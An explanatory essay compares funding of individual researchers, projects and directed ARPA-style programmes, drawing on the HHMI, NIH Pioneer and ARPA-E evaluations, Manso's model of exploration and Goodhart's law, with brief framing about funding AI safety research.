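# Funding researchers or funding programmes: how metrics shape science and AI safety research

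## Five choices every research funder makes

Much of the money that governments, charities and companies spend on research takes the form of grants. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) defines a grant as an advance payment for results that nobody can fully specify beforehand. Unlike a lender, the funder cannot ask for the money back if the work fails, and unlike the buyer in a research contract, it does not tell the researcher exactly what to deliver. The sponsor of a prize pays only after somebody has succeeded.

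Funders can award money to a project, a person or a programme. A project grant pays for the work set out in a proposal. A person-based award goes to a researcher or small team chosen for ability, who are free to decide what to study. A directed programme is a set of awards, usually run by a programme director, that serve a goal the funder has chosen. Scientists and officials have argued for decades about which produces the best research.

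The argument also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Developers train the leading systems on very large amounts of text and other data instead of writing out the rules they follow, so a system can behave in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot readily explain. Some safety researchers look for training methods that make a system reliably do what people want. Others study the computations inside a trained system, test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or design safeguards in case it misbehaves. Charities, governments and AI companies pay for this work. The field is young, so many applicants have little past work to show. It also aims to prevent certain events, which leaves a funder without an obvious result to count.

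### The origin of "fund people, not projects"

Project grants have drawn complaints almost since they began. During the Great Depression, the Rockefeller Foundation stopped funding whole institutions and began funding single projects, typically for three years at about $6,700 a year. Azoulay and Li recount that Alan Gregg, one of the foundation's senior officers, protested in 1937 that short-term grants made "a mockery of long-term planning". The modern project grant, for which scientists propose the topic and other scientists review the proposal, took shape at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1946.

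J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist whom admirers of person-based funding often cite, looked for the best people but also fixed the subject they would work on. He was the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office, founded in 1962 by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), a research agency of the US Defense Department. He later said that he was "just deliberately trying to get the best people I could find", and Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* takes this as a preference for good people over specific projects. According to Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, the office existed to make military command and control more flexible, and Licklider emphasised time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once. By his own account, he turned down at least one mathematical proposal that he thought very good, because it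 lay outside what he could judge.

Venture Research, a scheme run by Donald Braben and paid for by the oil company BP, left the subject open. It used no peer review, deadlines or milestones, according to Times Higher Education's *Searching for credible heretics*. Applicants sent in a page at most, or telephoned. The organisers thought about one proposal in ten potentially transformative and invited those applicants for long conversations. RAND's *Venture Research* reports that the scheme spent £20 million on about 30 researchers and small teams between 1980 and 1990. Braben (2015), in *Innovative Science*, gives a similar cost but 37 groups and an end date of 1993. He credits the groups with at least 14 major discoveries and says peer reviewers had rejected all of them, except possibly one. This is the founder's own tally, with no comparison group. Hill, in *Venture research and diversity*,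 sees some place for such a fund but thinks Braben's case rests on a particular reading of history and overlooks existing ways for researchers to pursue unusual ideas.

The slogan "Fund people not projects" was the title of a 2011 commentary in *Nature* by John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford. He complained that scientists spend their time writing, reviewing and administering grants, and that having to promise specific results encourages exaggeration or dull projects. He considered several remedies, including equal shares for everyone, lotteries, expert assessment of whole careers, and automatic formulas. In *Fund people not projects?*, Broman (2011) replied that peer review largely works well and that none of the alternatives would improve on it. The phrase was still in use in 2020, when Nintil published *Fund People, not projects*, which had grown into a series of five essays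 by February 2021.

Licklider, Braben and Ioannidis recommended different arrangements. Licklider chose people to work on a subject he had already picked, Braben let the people he chose pick their own, and Ioannidis was willing to consider selecting people by formula.

### What a funder has to decide

"People or programmes" runs together five decisions:

- what to select: a person, a project or a programme
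- what information to select on, such as a proposal, an interview, referees' opinions or publication counts
- the terms of the award: its length, the researcher's freedom to change direction, and how much failure the funder will tolerate
- how far to concentrate the money on a few recipients
- how to score the results when the award comes up for renewal

A funder can make each of these choices separately. When Ioannidis wrote, the MacArthur Fellows Program picked 20 to 30 people a year through careful peer assessment and gave each $500,000 over five years, with no need to justify how they spent it. He also calculated that if NIH divided half of its $31.2 billion research budget equally among 300,000 researchers, each would get a little over $50,000 a year. Both schemes fund people, but the MacArthur programme is extremely selective, while an equal division involves no selection.

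### An R01 grant

The R01 is NIH's oldest type of grant, and it pays for what NIH calls "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project". The money legally goes to the scientist's institution (NIH, 2026).

Reviewers work mainly from the proposal. They give one score for the research's importance and another for its rigour and feasibility. They also consider the investigator's expertise and the institution's resources, without scoring these separately, and then give an overall score for the project's likely impact. The committee generally discusses only the top half of the applications. An advisory council then reviews applications again, and NIH weighs their scientific merit against its priorities and the money available.

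Who the applicant is still matters here. Broman's impression was that prominent scientists can get sketchy ideas funded, while obscure scientists need an extremely strong case. He gave no data, but the review criteria do allow for this.

An R01 lasts five years at most. The recipient reports progress every year, and NIH can end the grant if it decides the work no longer serves the programme's goals or the agency's priorities. To renew the grant, the scientist applies again, and reviewers consider the progress made in the last funding period.

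The money reaches thousands of laboratories, though fewer than before. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) records 42,022 applications for R01s and equivalent grants and 5,471 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 21.6% two years earlier. Part of the fall probably came from a change in the timing of payments. From June 2025 NIH had to spend half of its remaining money for new project grants on awards funded in full at the start, which it expected to concentrate funding on fewer researchers.

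### An HHMI appointment

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, hires biologists and biomedical scientists, who keep their academic posts and laboratories at their universities. HHMI promises them the freedom to pursue their "boldest ideas".

Candidates must have held their first independent faculty post for at least seven years, so they all have a track record, meaning work they have already produced. The application includes a brief research statement and the candidate's five most significant scientific contributions, according to *Grants 360°*, an informal guide for applicants. In the 2024 competition, HHMI also considered how well candidates mentor younger scientists (UMass Amherst, 2024).

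Each appointment runs for seven years and brings roughly $11 million, including salary, or about $1.6 million a year. The average R01-equivalent award in 2024, before the new payment rule, was about $606,000. GEN's *HHMI names 26 new investigators while investing $300M in their work* reports that the programme already had more than 250 scientists when that group joined.

HHMI can renew an appointment indefinitely. According to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*, its scientific leadership decides based on a panel's assessment. The standard for renewal seems to have varied. In 2011 Ioannidis wrote that renewal after five years usually required only simple documentation of effort, with results needed after ten. *Grants 360°* describes a renewal process essentially the same as the original competition. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*, investigators can also request a two-year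 phase-out, during which HHMI pays their full salary and leaves the laboratory budget unchanged. Someone with seven years of funding and the option of a phase-out can survive a failed experiment more easily than someone who must renew an R01, and researchers have tried to measure whether HHMI scientists do take more risks.

### An ARPA-style programme

For example, staff at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's counterpart to DARPA, saw a gap in research on semiconductor materials and designed a programme called SWITCHES to fill it. The programme sought high-voltage devices (roughly 200 to 2,000 volts) that would waste less energy, switch faster and work at higher temperatures. Azoulay and Li explain that the agency asked for applications only after it had designed the programme.

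The funder chooses a goal first, then the teams that might reach it. It relies heavily on the technical judgement of a programme director, who typically visits laboratories, talks to researchers and takes advice from reviewers without being bound by their scores. Awards usually last a few years and carry milestones. The director can move money from a team that is falling behind to one that is doing well, so a team that misses a milestone can lose its funding even when the programme as a whole takes large risks. The money goes to a modest number of teams working on one problem. Renewal matters less than in the other two arrangements because the programme ends. The agency can compare the results with technical targets it set at the start.

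Fuchs (2019), in *ARPA*, charts funders by whether ideas come from investigators or from a mission, and by whether investigators or programme staff control the work. HHMI is towards the investigators' end on both, and DARPA is towards the opposite end. The chart is useful, but it omits how concentrated funding is and how results are scored. A funder could match HHMI on both criteria and still judge its scientists by counting their papers.

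### Track records and metrics

Person-based awards still involve metrics, the numbers that stand for research quality or progress. *Should we fund projects or people?* (2011), a blog post, concedes that funders who pick people carefully can be fairly sure of getting high-impact papers, but asks whether such papers amount to lasting success. Reading each candidate's work closely is also slow. Ioannidis thought the effort could become prohibitive for a funder that makes thousands of awards, so he considered automatic formulas. He found most formulas then in use crude because they counted publications or rated an article by the journal that printed it.

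The simplest measure of influence is the citation count, the number of times later publications refer to a paper or to a researcher's work as a whole. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years received in that year. If a journal published a total of 200 articles in 2023 and 2024, and other papers cited them 1,000 times during 2025, its impact factor for 2025 is 5. Any one of those articles may have been cited far more than five times, or not at all.

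The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines output and citations for one researcher. It is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. If a researcher's five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations, h is 4, because four papers have at least four citations but there are not five with at least five. It would still be 4 if the top paper had 10,000 citations.

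Computing researchers often compare AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Netflix used a similar method in a contest it announced in 2006, which offered $1 million for a better film-recommendation algorithm. The company supplied a large dataset and scored every entry by a single measure of prediction error. More than 2,000 teams entered. Azoulay and Li use the case to show how unusual such conditions are, since funders of exploratory research often cannot say in advance what a winning result would look like.

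Ioannidis expected researchers to game any index that decided their funding, and he suggested excluding self-citations and adjusting for the number of co-authors. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

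### Would the winners have done well anyway?

People also use metrics to test whether a kind of award works. Suppose a chemist who publishes four widely cited papers a year wins a large person-based prize and then publishes five a year, while the average chemist publishes one. She is now four papers a year ahead of the average. But if she would have kept publishing four without the prize, the prize produced only one paper of that lead. That paper is the treatment effect, the difference caused by the award. The other three are a selection effect, because the committee picked a chemist who was already unusually productive.

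Nobody can observe what a prizewinner would have done without the prize, so researchers compare winners with similar scientists who did not win. Ioannidis doubted that such matching could be perfect. In one study, HHMI investigators produced more high-impact papers and won more recognition than matched scientists with NIH grants, but he objected that the prestige of the HHMI name might itself bring some of the recognition. He wanted funders to assign consenting scientists to different funding schemes at random and compare how they did, though he warned that the trial would need a long follow-up.

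## What long, flexible funding does to scientists' work

A scientist whose grant runs out in three years has good reason to pick a project that will produce papers within two. Supporters of person-based awards think the same scientist would try less certain ideas if given more time and freedom. An economic model describes when this should happen, and several studies compare scientists who hold such awards with those who do not. None of these studies had the random assignment of awards that Ioannidis had wanted.

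### Why a funder might tolerate failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can succeed or fail in each of two periods. In each period, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance is uncertain, or shirk. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one. Economists call trying the new method exploration and repeating the conventional one exploitation. The employer sees successes and failures but cannot see which method the worker used.

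Suppose a biologist has two years of funding. Her conventional method works half the time, so she can expect one success from using it twice. She gives the new method a 40% chance in the first year. If it works, she will put its chance in the second year at 80%, and if it fails, she will go back to the conventional method. Her expected number of successes is then:

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

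If the scientist tries the new method, she has on average 0.1 fewer successes in the first year and slightly more than 0.1 extra in the second, because of what she has learned. By Manso's formula, she should try the new method as long as its chance of success in the first year is above about 38.5%.

This calculation assumes that she can switch methods and that the funder keeps paying her after a failure. The table shows how many successes she could expect to get credit for under different terms.

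| Terms of the award | Starts with the new method | Uses only the conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, free to switch, every success counts | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Two years, must keep to the method she proposed | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Funding stops if the first year fails | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Two years, free to switch, only a second-year success counts | 0.62 | 0.50 |

If the funder holds the scientist to her proposal, she cannot abandon the new method when it fails, so exploring is not worth the risk. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) add this case to the model to represent project grants. They prove that anyone who would explore under a project grant would also explore if free to switch methods, but some people would explore only if free to switch. If funding stops after a bad first year, the conventional method is slightly better for her because it is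 more likely to get her to the second year. If the funder counts only second-year success, exploring becomes more attractive because an early failure doesn't count against her.

In Manso's analysis, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for a first-year success on its own, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays for success in the second year, which also gives the worker a reason not to shirk. Sometimes it also pays for an early failure, depending on whether that failure or two successes in a row would be better evidence that the worker explored. A first-year failure is 1.2 times as likely if the biologist tries the new method (60% against 50%), while two successes are 1.28 times as likely (32% against 25%), so the funder should reward two successes. The charts in Manso's paper use a riskier new method, with a 30% chance of success at first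 and 70% after a success. Two successes are then less likely with the new method than with the old one, so failure is the better evidence, and the employer pays for it if the new method is demanding enough for the worker.

With those riskier odds, exploring for two years yields 0.86 successes, compared with 1.00 from the conventional method. A researcher who tried the new method once, then kept whichever looked better, would need five years to come out ahead. The simplest argument for long awards is that a researcher needs time to use what she learns from trying a new method.

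In the model, removing the threat of dismissal can either help or hurt, because the threat pushes people towards safe work but also discourages them from doing nothing. Workers also need prompt feedback so that they can change course after a failure, and they have to believe the promise that failure will be tolerated. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. Its target failure rate was 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team would lose acceptance within the bank if too many experiments failed.

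Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. But a different model leads to nearly the opposite advice. According to the research blog Nintil, Vilkkumaa and colleagues calculated in 2015 that a funder who wants breakthroughs should start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that this calculation assumes a fixed supply of projects. Researchers propose what they think funders will support, so they may never propose slow projects if they expect them to be cut early.

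### The HHMI study

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH awarded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the technique. He later wrote that failure would have abruptly ended his NIH funding.

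Azoulay and colleagues begin with this story because they suspect that few scientists would take the same gamble, though it also shows that a project grant can leave a determined scientist some room to switch. To find out whether different funding terms lead to different work, they compared HHMI investigators with scientists who depended on NIH funding.

The study covered 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. Most began with a five-year term, though some had three or seven years, depending on their academic rank. HHMI ended 15.5% of the appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. The number of papers a scientist had published made no detectable difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second. This fits HHMI's reputation for forgiving a slow start, but only about 11 scientists left at the first review, too few to rule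 out a modest effect.

For the comparison group, Azoulay and colleagues chose 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Elite juries had also picked these scientists for their promise, but the prizes were worth only about 35% of a typical R01 and were paid once, so the winners still had to compete for NIH grants. They were, on average, less accomplished than the HHMI group. Before appointment, the average HHMI investigator had published 8.5 papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences for their year, compared with 3.7 for the average prize winner.

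To correct for such differences, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from publications, NIH funding, gender, type of degree, type of laboratory and career age. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators, a method called propensity weighting. In one version, a prize winner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, and one with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. The researchers removed four HHMI investigators whose records were too strong to compare with anybody's and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, leaving 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners.

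Azoulay and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose HHMI investigators go from three highly cited papers to seven, while similar prize winners go from three to five. The first group gains four and the second gains two, so the estimated effect of the appointment is two papers. This method removes any constant difference between the groups, such as in talent, but it fails if the HHMI scientists were already improving faster. Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists' output had risen just before appointment, so they preferred an estimate that compares changes after weighting the prize winners.

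The table converts the study's main estimates into percentages. Each figure shows how much more HHMI investigators published because of their appointment, if the method is right.

| Method | All papers | Top 5% by citations | Top 1% by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison after appointment | 52% | 108% | 162% |
| Weighted comparison after appointment | 25% | 67% | 126% |
| Difference-in-differences, unweighted | 19% | 34% | 44% |
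| Difference-in-differences, weighted (preferred) | 39% | 55% | 97% |

Under every method, the effect is largest for the most-cited papers, but its size is much less certain. The preferred estimate for top-1% papers has a rough 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 215%. The two groups published at similar rates for three years after appointment, so a funder that evaluated the scheme then would have found no gain. HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

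### Did HHMI scientists take more risks?

If HHMI investigators had become bolder, they should have had more failures as well as more successes. Azoulay and colleagues first counted papers in the bottom quarter by citations, those with about three or fewer. HHMI investigators seemed to publish more of these, but scientists at this level rarely publish such papers, and the estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

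The researchers then compared each scientist's later papers with his or her earlier ones. They called a paper a "flop" if it ranked below everything the scientist had published before the appointment date, and a "hit" if it ranked above everything. For example, the least-cited early paper by Iva Greenwald, an HHMI investigator at Columbia University, ranked at the 52nd percentile. After her appointment she published three papers that ranked at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles. All three count as flops, although even the lowest-ranked drew more citations than about a third of all articles.

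HHMI investigators published about 35% more flops than comparable prize winners, which Azoulay and colleagues take as evidence of riskier bets. They argue that if HHMI had simply chosen brilliant people, those people would not be expected to have more failures. But the weighted estimates put the investigators' total output about 25% higher and their flops 31% to 37% higher, so the share of their papers that flopped was only slightly higher. A scientist who writes more papers will write more weak ones without taking any extra risk. Citation records also omit projects that scientists gave up before writing anything, which may be the clearest failures.

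The evidence on topics is more direct. Librarians at the US National Library of Medicine label biomedical papers with standard keywords, which can show whether a scientist has changed subjects. After appointment, HHMI investigators reused about 10% fewer of their old keywords than the prize winners did. A wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also slightly newer, which suggests they studied more recent subjects.

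This last result is probably a difference of nearly 3%, or more than half a year, because the average keyword was about 23 years old and the small margins of error make sense only if the reported figure of 0.027 is a proportion. Nintil reads the figure as 0.027 years, or about ten days, and dismisses it. Even the larger shift is small, and only two of the study's five estimates of it are statistically significant at the 5% level.

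NIH's reviewers also judged the HHMI investigators' grant applications more harshly than the prize winners'. Azoulay and colleagues think the reviewers may have been penalising exploratory work, but acknowledge that scientists with HHMI money may simply have put less effort into their applications.

### Better terms or better scientists?

Weighting can balance only the characteristics that researchers measure. HHMI's panels first narrowed the field using visible achievements, then looked closely at each remaining candidate's record and plans. They may have recognised scientists who were about to do something original and might have done it without HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but they are somewhat reassured that the two groups had similar records of novelty before appointment.

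Nintil finds this insufficient and notes that the statistical model of HHMI's choices explains only about 16% of the variation in who won. It argues that the rest was probably judgement, because people who read the papers and met the candidates could see things that publication counts do not show. If the rest were luck, the low figure would not be a problem, because HHMI would have been choosing almost at random among similar scientists and the comparison would be excellent.

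The blog compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their returns over the past five years. Some of the top managers are skilled and others have been lucky, but their records look the same. Over the next five years, only the lucky ones fall back towards the average. If HHMI's panels could tell skilled scientists from lucky ones, the HHMI group would do better even if the award had no effect. Nintil sees a hint of this in the study's charts, where the prize winners' output of highly cited papers declines after the appointment date. On this view, the 44% estimate, from unweighted difference-in-differences, deserves more attention than the headline figure, but it is open to the same objection because it also assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the award.

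Even if HHMI did cause the improvement, its tolerance for failure may not be the reason. HHMI gave its scientists a great deal of money, and Azoulay and colleagues say these scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. They might have done as well with larger ordinary grants. Their change of topics is harder to explain by the extra money, although money can buy the equipment and staff that a new subject requires.

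Ioannidis suspected that HHMI investigators' papers gained citations from the prestige of the appointment. A related study tested this by checking whether scientists' older papers, which HHMI could not have improved, gained citations after the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues report that the gain was very modest. Another possibility is that HHMI laboratories attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 scientists who later won early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners they were compared with trained only 90. If talented students brought new ideas with them, the award worked partly by moving talent between laboratories, and a funder that gave every laboratory the same terms would not get the same benefit.

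The contrast with NIH has also shrunk since the study, which describes a typical R01 as lasting three years, based on grants that began between 1970 and 2002. Nintil found that three-year R01s were already uncommon by 2011. HHMI investigators also often apply for NIH grants to supplement their budgets. For both reasons, the results are a better guide to the 1990s than to choosing between the two funders now.

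Azoulay and colleagues say their findings are not a critique of NIH, and they do not recommend that NIH simply copy HHMI. The HHMI investigators were an elite, and less exceptional scientists might respond differently to the same freedom. HHMI's reviews take a lot of eminent scientists' time, and the quality of the reviews could fall if there were many more of them. NIH also has to spread its money across many institutions and justify its choices to Congress, and those choices may be easier to justify when NIH can point to a particular project. When the study first came out, Azoulay told MIT News that he and his colleagues hoped to start a discussion about how to manage research money as well as how much to spend.

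### Judging people by the numbers that selected them

The HHMI study's argument is also circular. HHMI's panels looked for a "big hit", a high-impact paper that the candidate had written without their mentor. According to Azoulay and colleagues, each extra top-1% paper from a candidate's own laboratory raised the chance of appointment by three or four percentage points. The study then judged the programme largely by how many top-1% papers its investigators later published. When a funder picks people who attract citations, their later citation counts will tend to make the choice look wise, whether or not citations reflect the value of the work.

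Difference-in-differences reduces the problem by counting only the increase in citations as HHMI's effect, but it does not remove it. A scientist with several famous papers may find it easier to get the next one noticed, in which case citations would keep growing even if the research did not change. Citation counts may also cause the opposite error by undervaluing novel work, which would hide some of the benefit of exploring.

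Other honours have the same weakness. The National Academy of Sciences elected about a third of the HHMI investigators but 4% of the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues give this little weight because existing members elect new ones, and many existing members were HHMI investigators.

### NIH's Pioneer Award

NIH's Director's Pioneer Award resembles HHMI's scheme. It pays about $700,000 a year for up to five years and asks for a broad account of the research instead of a detailed plan. Nintil summarises an evaluation of the 35 scientists who won it between 2004 and 2006. The evaluators compared the winners with HHMI investigators, unsuccessful finalists, matched R01 holders and a random set of R01 holders. They counted citations and asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

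The experts rated the Pioneers' papers well above those of matched R01 holders. The bottom of the Pioneers' middle range was about level with the top of the matched group's. HHMI papers scored slightly higher than the Pioneers', and the finalists' papers generally scored between those of the Pioneers and the matched group. These ratings are a useful check on citations, but they were not fully independent of them. The experts read papers that the scientists had named as their best work, and when a scientist had named fewer than five, the evaluators chose the rest by their own rules.

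Finalists should make a better comparison group than ordinary grant holders, because the same committee seriously considered them. But they had slightly weaker citation records than the winners before the award, and their proposals may have been more conservative. The gap between the groups seemed to widen after the award. Nintil concludes that the award may have caused some of the best papers, but that the evaluation cannot prove it.

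In an earlier evaluation, seven of 21 Pioneers said they had changed their project and six of 21 thought theirs had failed, so at least some of them used the freedom to take a risk. The evaluation also found that about 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea anyway, at least in part, and 24% pursued it completely, using other grants or working without funding. For those ideas, the award would have paid for research that happened in some form without it. The award's reviewers tried to avoid this, and turned down some applicants they considered excellent because other funders would probably support them.

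The award was also expensive. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers between them, and Nintil reports that the same money would have produced about twice as many if NIH had spent it on randomly chosen R01s. Most random sets of R01s with the same total cost would also have collected more citations overall. This matters less if a funder wants a few outstanding results rather than a large amount of good research. The Pioneers' best papers attracted more citations than the best papers from the random grants, but the evaluation does not compare them per dollar. Returns may diminish as awards grow, which would favour smaller awards even if flexibility helps.

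### Lifelong funding inside NIH

NIH also employs about 1,200 lead scientists in its own laboratories, where they do not have to apply for grants. They receive about 10% of its funding, and their support is closer to lifelong than anything HHMI offers. If long horizons and freedom lead to original work, these intramural scientists should do more original work than the extramural scientists whom NIH funds at universities.

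Nintil roughly compares groups of scientists by their Nobel Prizes. Intramural scientists have won six, or about five for every 1,000 current scientists, against about 0.5 per 1,000 for NIH-funded researchers in general and 128 per 1,000 for HHMI investigators. As Nintil acknowledges, these rates divide decades of prizes by today's staff numbers. They also don't account for how each group was chosen. HHMI recruits scientists already near the top of their fields, while critics have said federal pay scales and promotion rules make it hard for NIH to hire and keep the best people. A poor intramural record could therefore result from weak recruitment even if lifelong funding works well, and a good one could come from careful selection in the past. Azoulay and Li knew of no study that had separated the effects of selection and funding.

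Canada missed a similar opportunity to learn whether long grants improve science. Its health research agency spent about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget on seven-year Foundation Grants, which supported a researcher's whole programme. It then closed the scheme because of inequalities between men and women, research areas and institutions. Nintil could find no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

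### What scientists say they would do with a longer grant

HHMI changes many things at once, including the length of support, the amount of money, the freedom to switch projects and the quality of feedback, so it is hard to tell which of them makes the difference. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the effects of length and amount by asking American professors about hypothetical grants. They make a similar criticism of a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues, which compared researchers who had more competitive funding with those who had less.

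The researchers emailed a survey to 131,672 professors at about 150 large research institutions and used answers from 4,175. It asked each person to imagine suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked, with a randomly set value between $100,000 and $2 million and a length between two and ten years. Respondents then chose from a list of five changes, picking the two most important that the grant would let them make. The most common choices were enlarging existing projects (61%) and pursuing riskier ones (53%), followed by working faster (36%), moving in new directions (33%) and making their results more reliable (17%).

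The survey assigned the grants at random, so any difference in answers between people who imagined long grants and those who imagined short ones must come from the grant or from chance. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. This fits Manso's model, because a long grant does not protect an assistant professor from losing her job after a failure. Longer grants also made professors less concerned with speed, whether or not they had tenure.

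Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their current projects and less likely to move into new areas. If scientists behave the same way in practice, HHMI's money alone would not explain why its investigators changed topics.

All these effects were small. According to Myers and Tham, lengthening or enlarging a grant by 15% to 30% would change the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. HHMI extended its terms from five years to seven, which it said would let scientists take more risk. That was a 40% increase, not far outside the 15% to 30% range.

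The survey has weaknesses. Only 3.3% of the professors completed it, although those who did resembled the rest in observable ways and the researchers adjusted for differences in willingness to respond. Respondents may not know how they would use money they do not have. They also had to choose exactly two changes, so their answers show how their priorities would shift but not whether their research would improve.

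The small effect in the survey is compatible with a large one at HHMI. The professors imagined one extra grant in an otherwise unchanged career, whereas HHMI investigators could expect much longer support, with a median of about 16 years according to Nintil, and a gradual phase-out if it ended. The survey does suggest that adding a year or two to ordinary grants will not reproduce HHMI's results.

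Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. They describe the value of a grant of amount A and duration D as A^γ × D^(1−γ), where a higher γ means money matters more. They estimate γ at about 0.8, so a 1% increase in the amount is worth roughly four times as much as a 1% increase in the length. On a five-year grant of $1 million, the formula implies that a professor would give up only about $45,000 for a sixth year, close to the survey's average of $50,000.

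Researchers who needed expensive equipment, could easily find other funding or were more comfortable with risk had the strongest preference for larger grants over longer ones. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants should therefore attract fewer applicants from costly fields and more who value security. If those grants produced unusual research, the change in who applied could account for much of it.

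NIH made such an offer in 2015, when it introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which gives scientists more time but less money. It hoped that recipients would follow new directions as they arose and that fewer laboratories would suddenly lose their support. Myers and Tham note that researchers' reactions were mixed, as their own estimates would predict. They think that changes in grant design affect who applies more than what recipients do. To learn whether MIRA makes scientists more adventurous, NIH would have to compare recipients with people who wanted the award just as much but did not receive it.

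## How directed programmes steer the choice of topics

The funder of a directed programme tells researchers which subjects to take up. HHMI did not do this, although its investigators changed subjects more than comparable scientists did.

The usual argument for steering the choice of topics is that scientists left to themselves neglect some important problems. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, accepts that scientists should know best which ideas are promising. But science rewards people for being first and for winning prestige, which he argues may draw them to different problems from those society most wants solved. Companies do not take on the neglected problems, because they often cannot capture the profits from basic research.

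### How an ARPA programme runs

Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007. *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the agency's purpose to an earlier National Academies report, which recommended energy research that could lead to new technologies instead of improving existing ones.

The head of ARPA-E hires programme directors for renewable three-year terms, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). A director designs a programme around a technical gap, as with the semiconductor programme SWITCHES, and must pitch it to the agency before any team can apply. Each programme has a narrow scope, an end date and no permanent staff. Other Energy Department programmes can run indefinitely, and their long-serving staff may be reluctant to close them.

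Directors keep making decisions after the projects start. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) describe these decisions as real options, a term from finance for the right to change an investment as new information arrives. ARPA-E staff can abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget or timetable.

Suppose ten teams each need $1 million a year for two years, and four of them have clearly failed by the end of the first year. A funder that cannot end grants early will spend the full $20 million, but a director can stop those four and give their remaining $4 million to teams that are doing well. This works only if the director can recognise failure early, but the benefits of HHMI's awards took four or five years to show.

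Supporters attribute the model's success to the director's authority. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for new ways of funding science, argues in *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) that whoever designs the research should also control the money. It cites Arati Prabhakar, a former head of DARPA, who gives this as a large part of the reason the model works. The National Academies were more cautious. They thought empowered directors and active management helped ARPA-E but did not ensure success, and that an agency without them would not necessarily fail.

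### What became of ARPA-E's start-ups

ARPA-E's directors tend to back proposals that divide the reviewers, and Goldstein and Kearney found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance. A 2020 study in *Nature Energy* by Anna Goldstein and three colleagues provides longer-term evidence. They followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by a related government programme and other clean-energy start-ups.

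The ARPA-E companies patented more than all three comparison groups. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups, judged by venture capital raised, survival, and sale or stock-market listing.

In Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein says that the agency's high-risk projects don't waste more public money than safer ones, contrary to what its opponents assume. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had funded.

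With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real commercial benefit. The comparison with rejected applicants may instead overstate ARPA-E's effect, since the agency presumably turned down many of them because they looked less promising. Patents are also a metric, and a company can file more of them without inventing anything more useful.

### Where the model fits

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue that the ARPA model suits only some kinds of research. They think the model needs a flexible organisation and directors with the authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them. They also set three conditions for the research field.

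- The research should serve a mission that a technology could fulfil. A director can ask for a semiconductor device that wastes less energy, but would struggle to write a similar target for pure mathematics.
- The technology should be young. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Near the start of the curve, researchers do not yet know which design will work, and a modest amount of money can make a large difference.
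- The existing system should be bad at turning ideas into technology. If investors already fund every promising company in a field, a government programme adds little.

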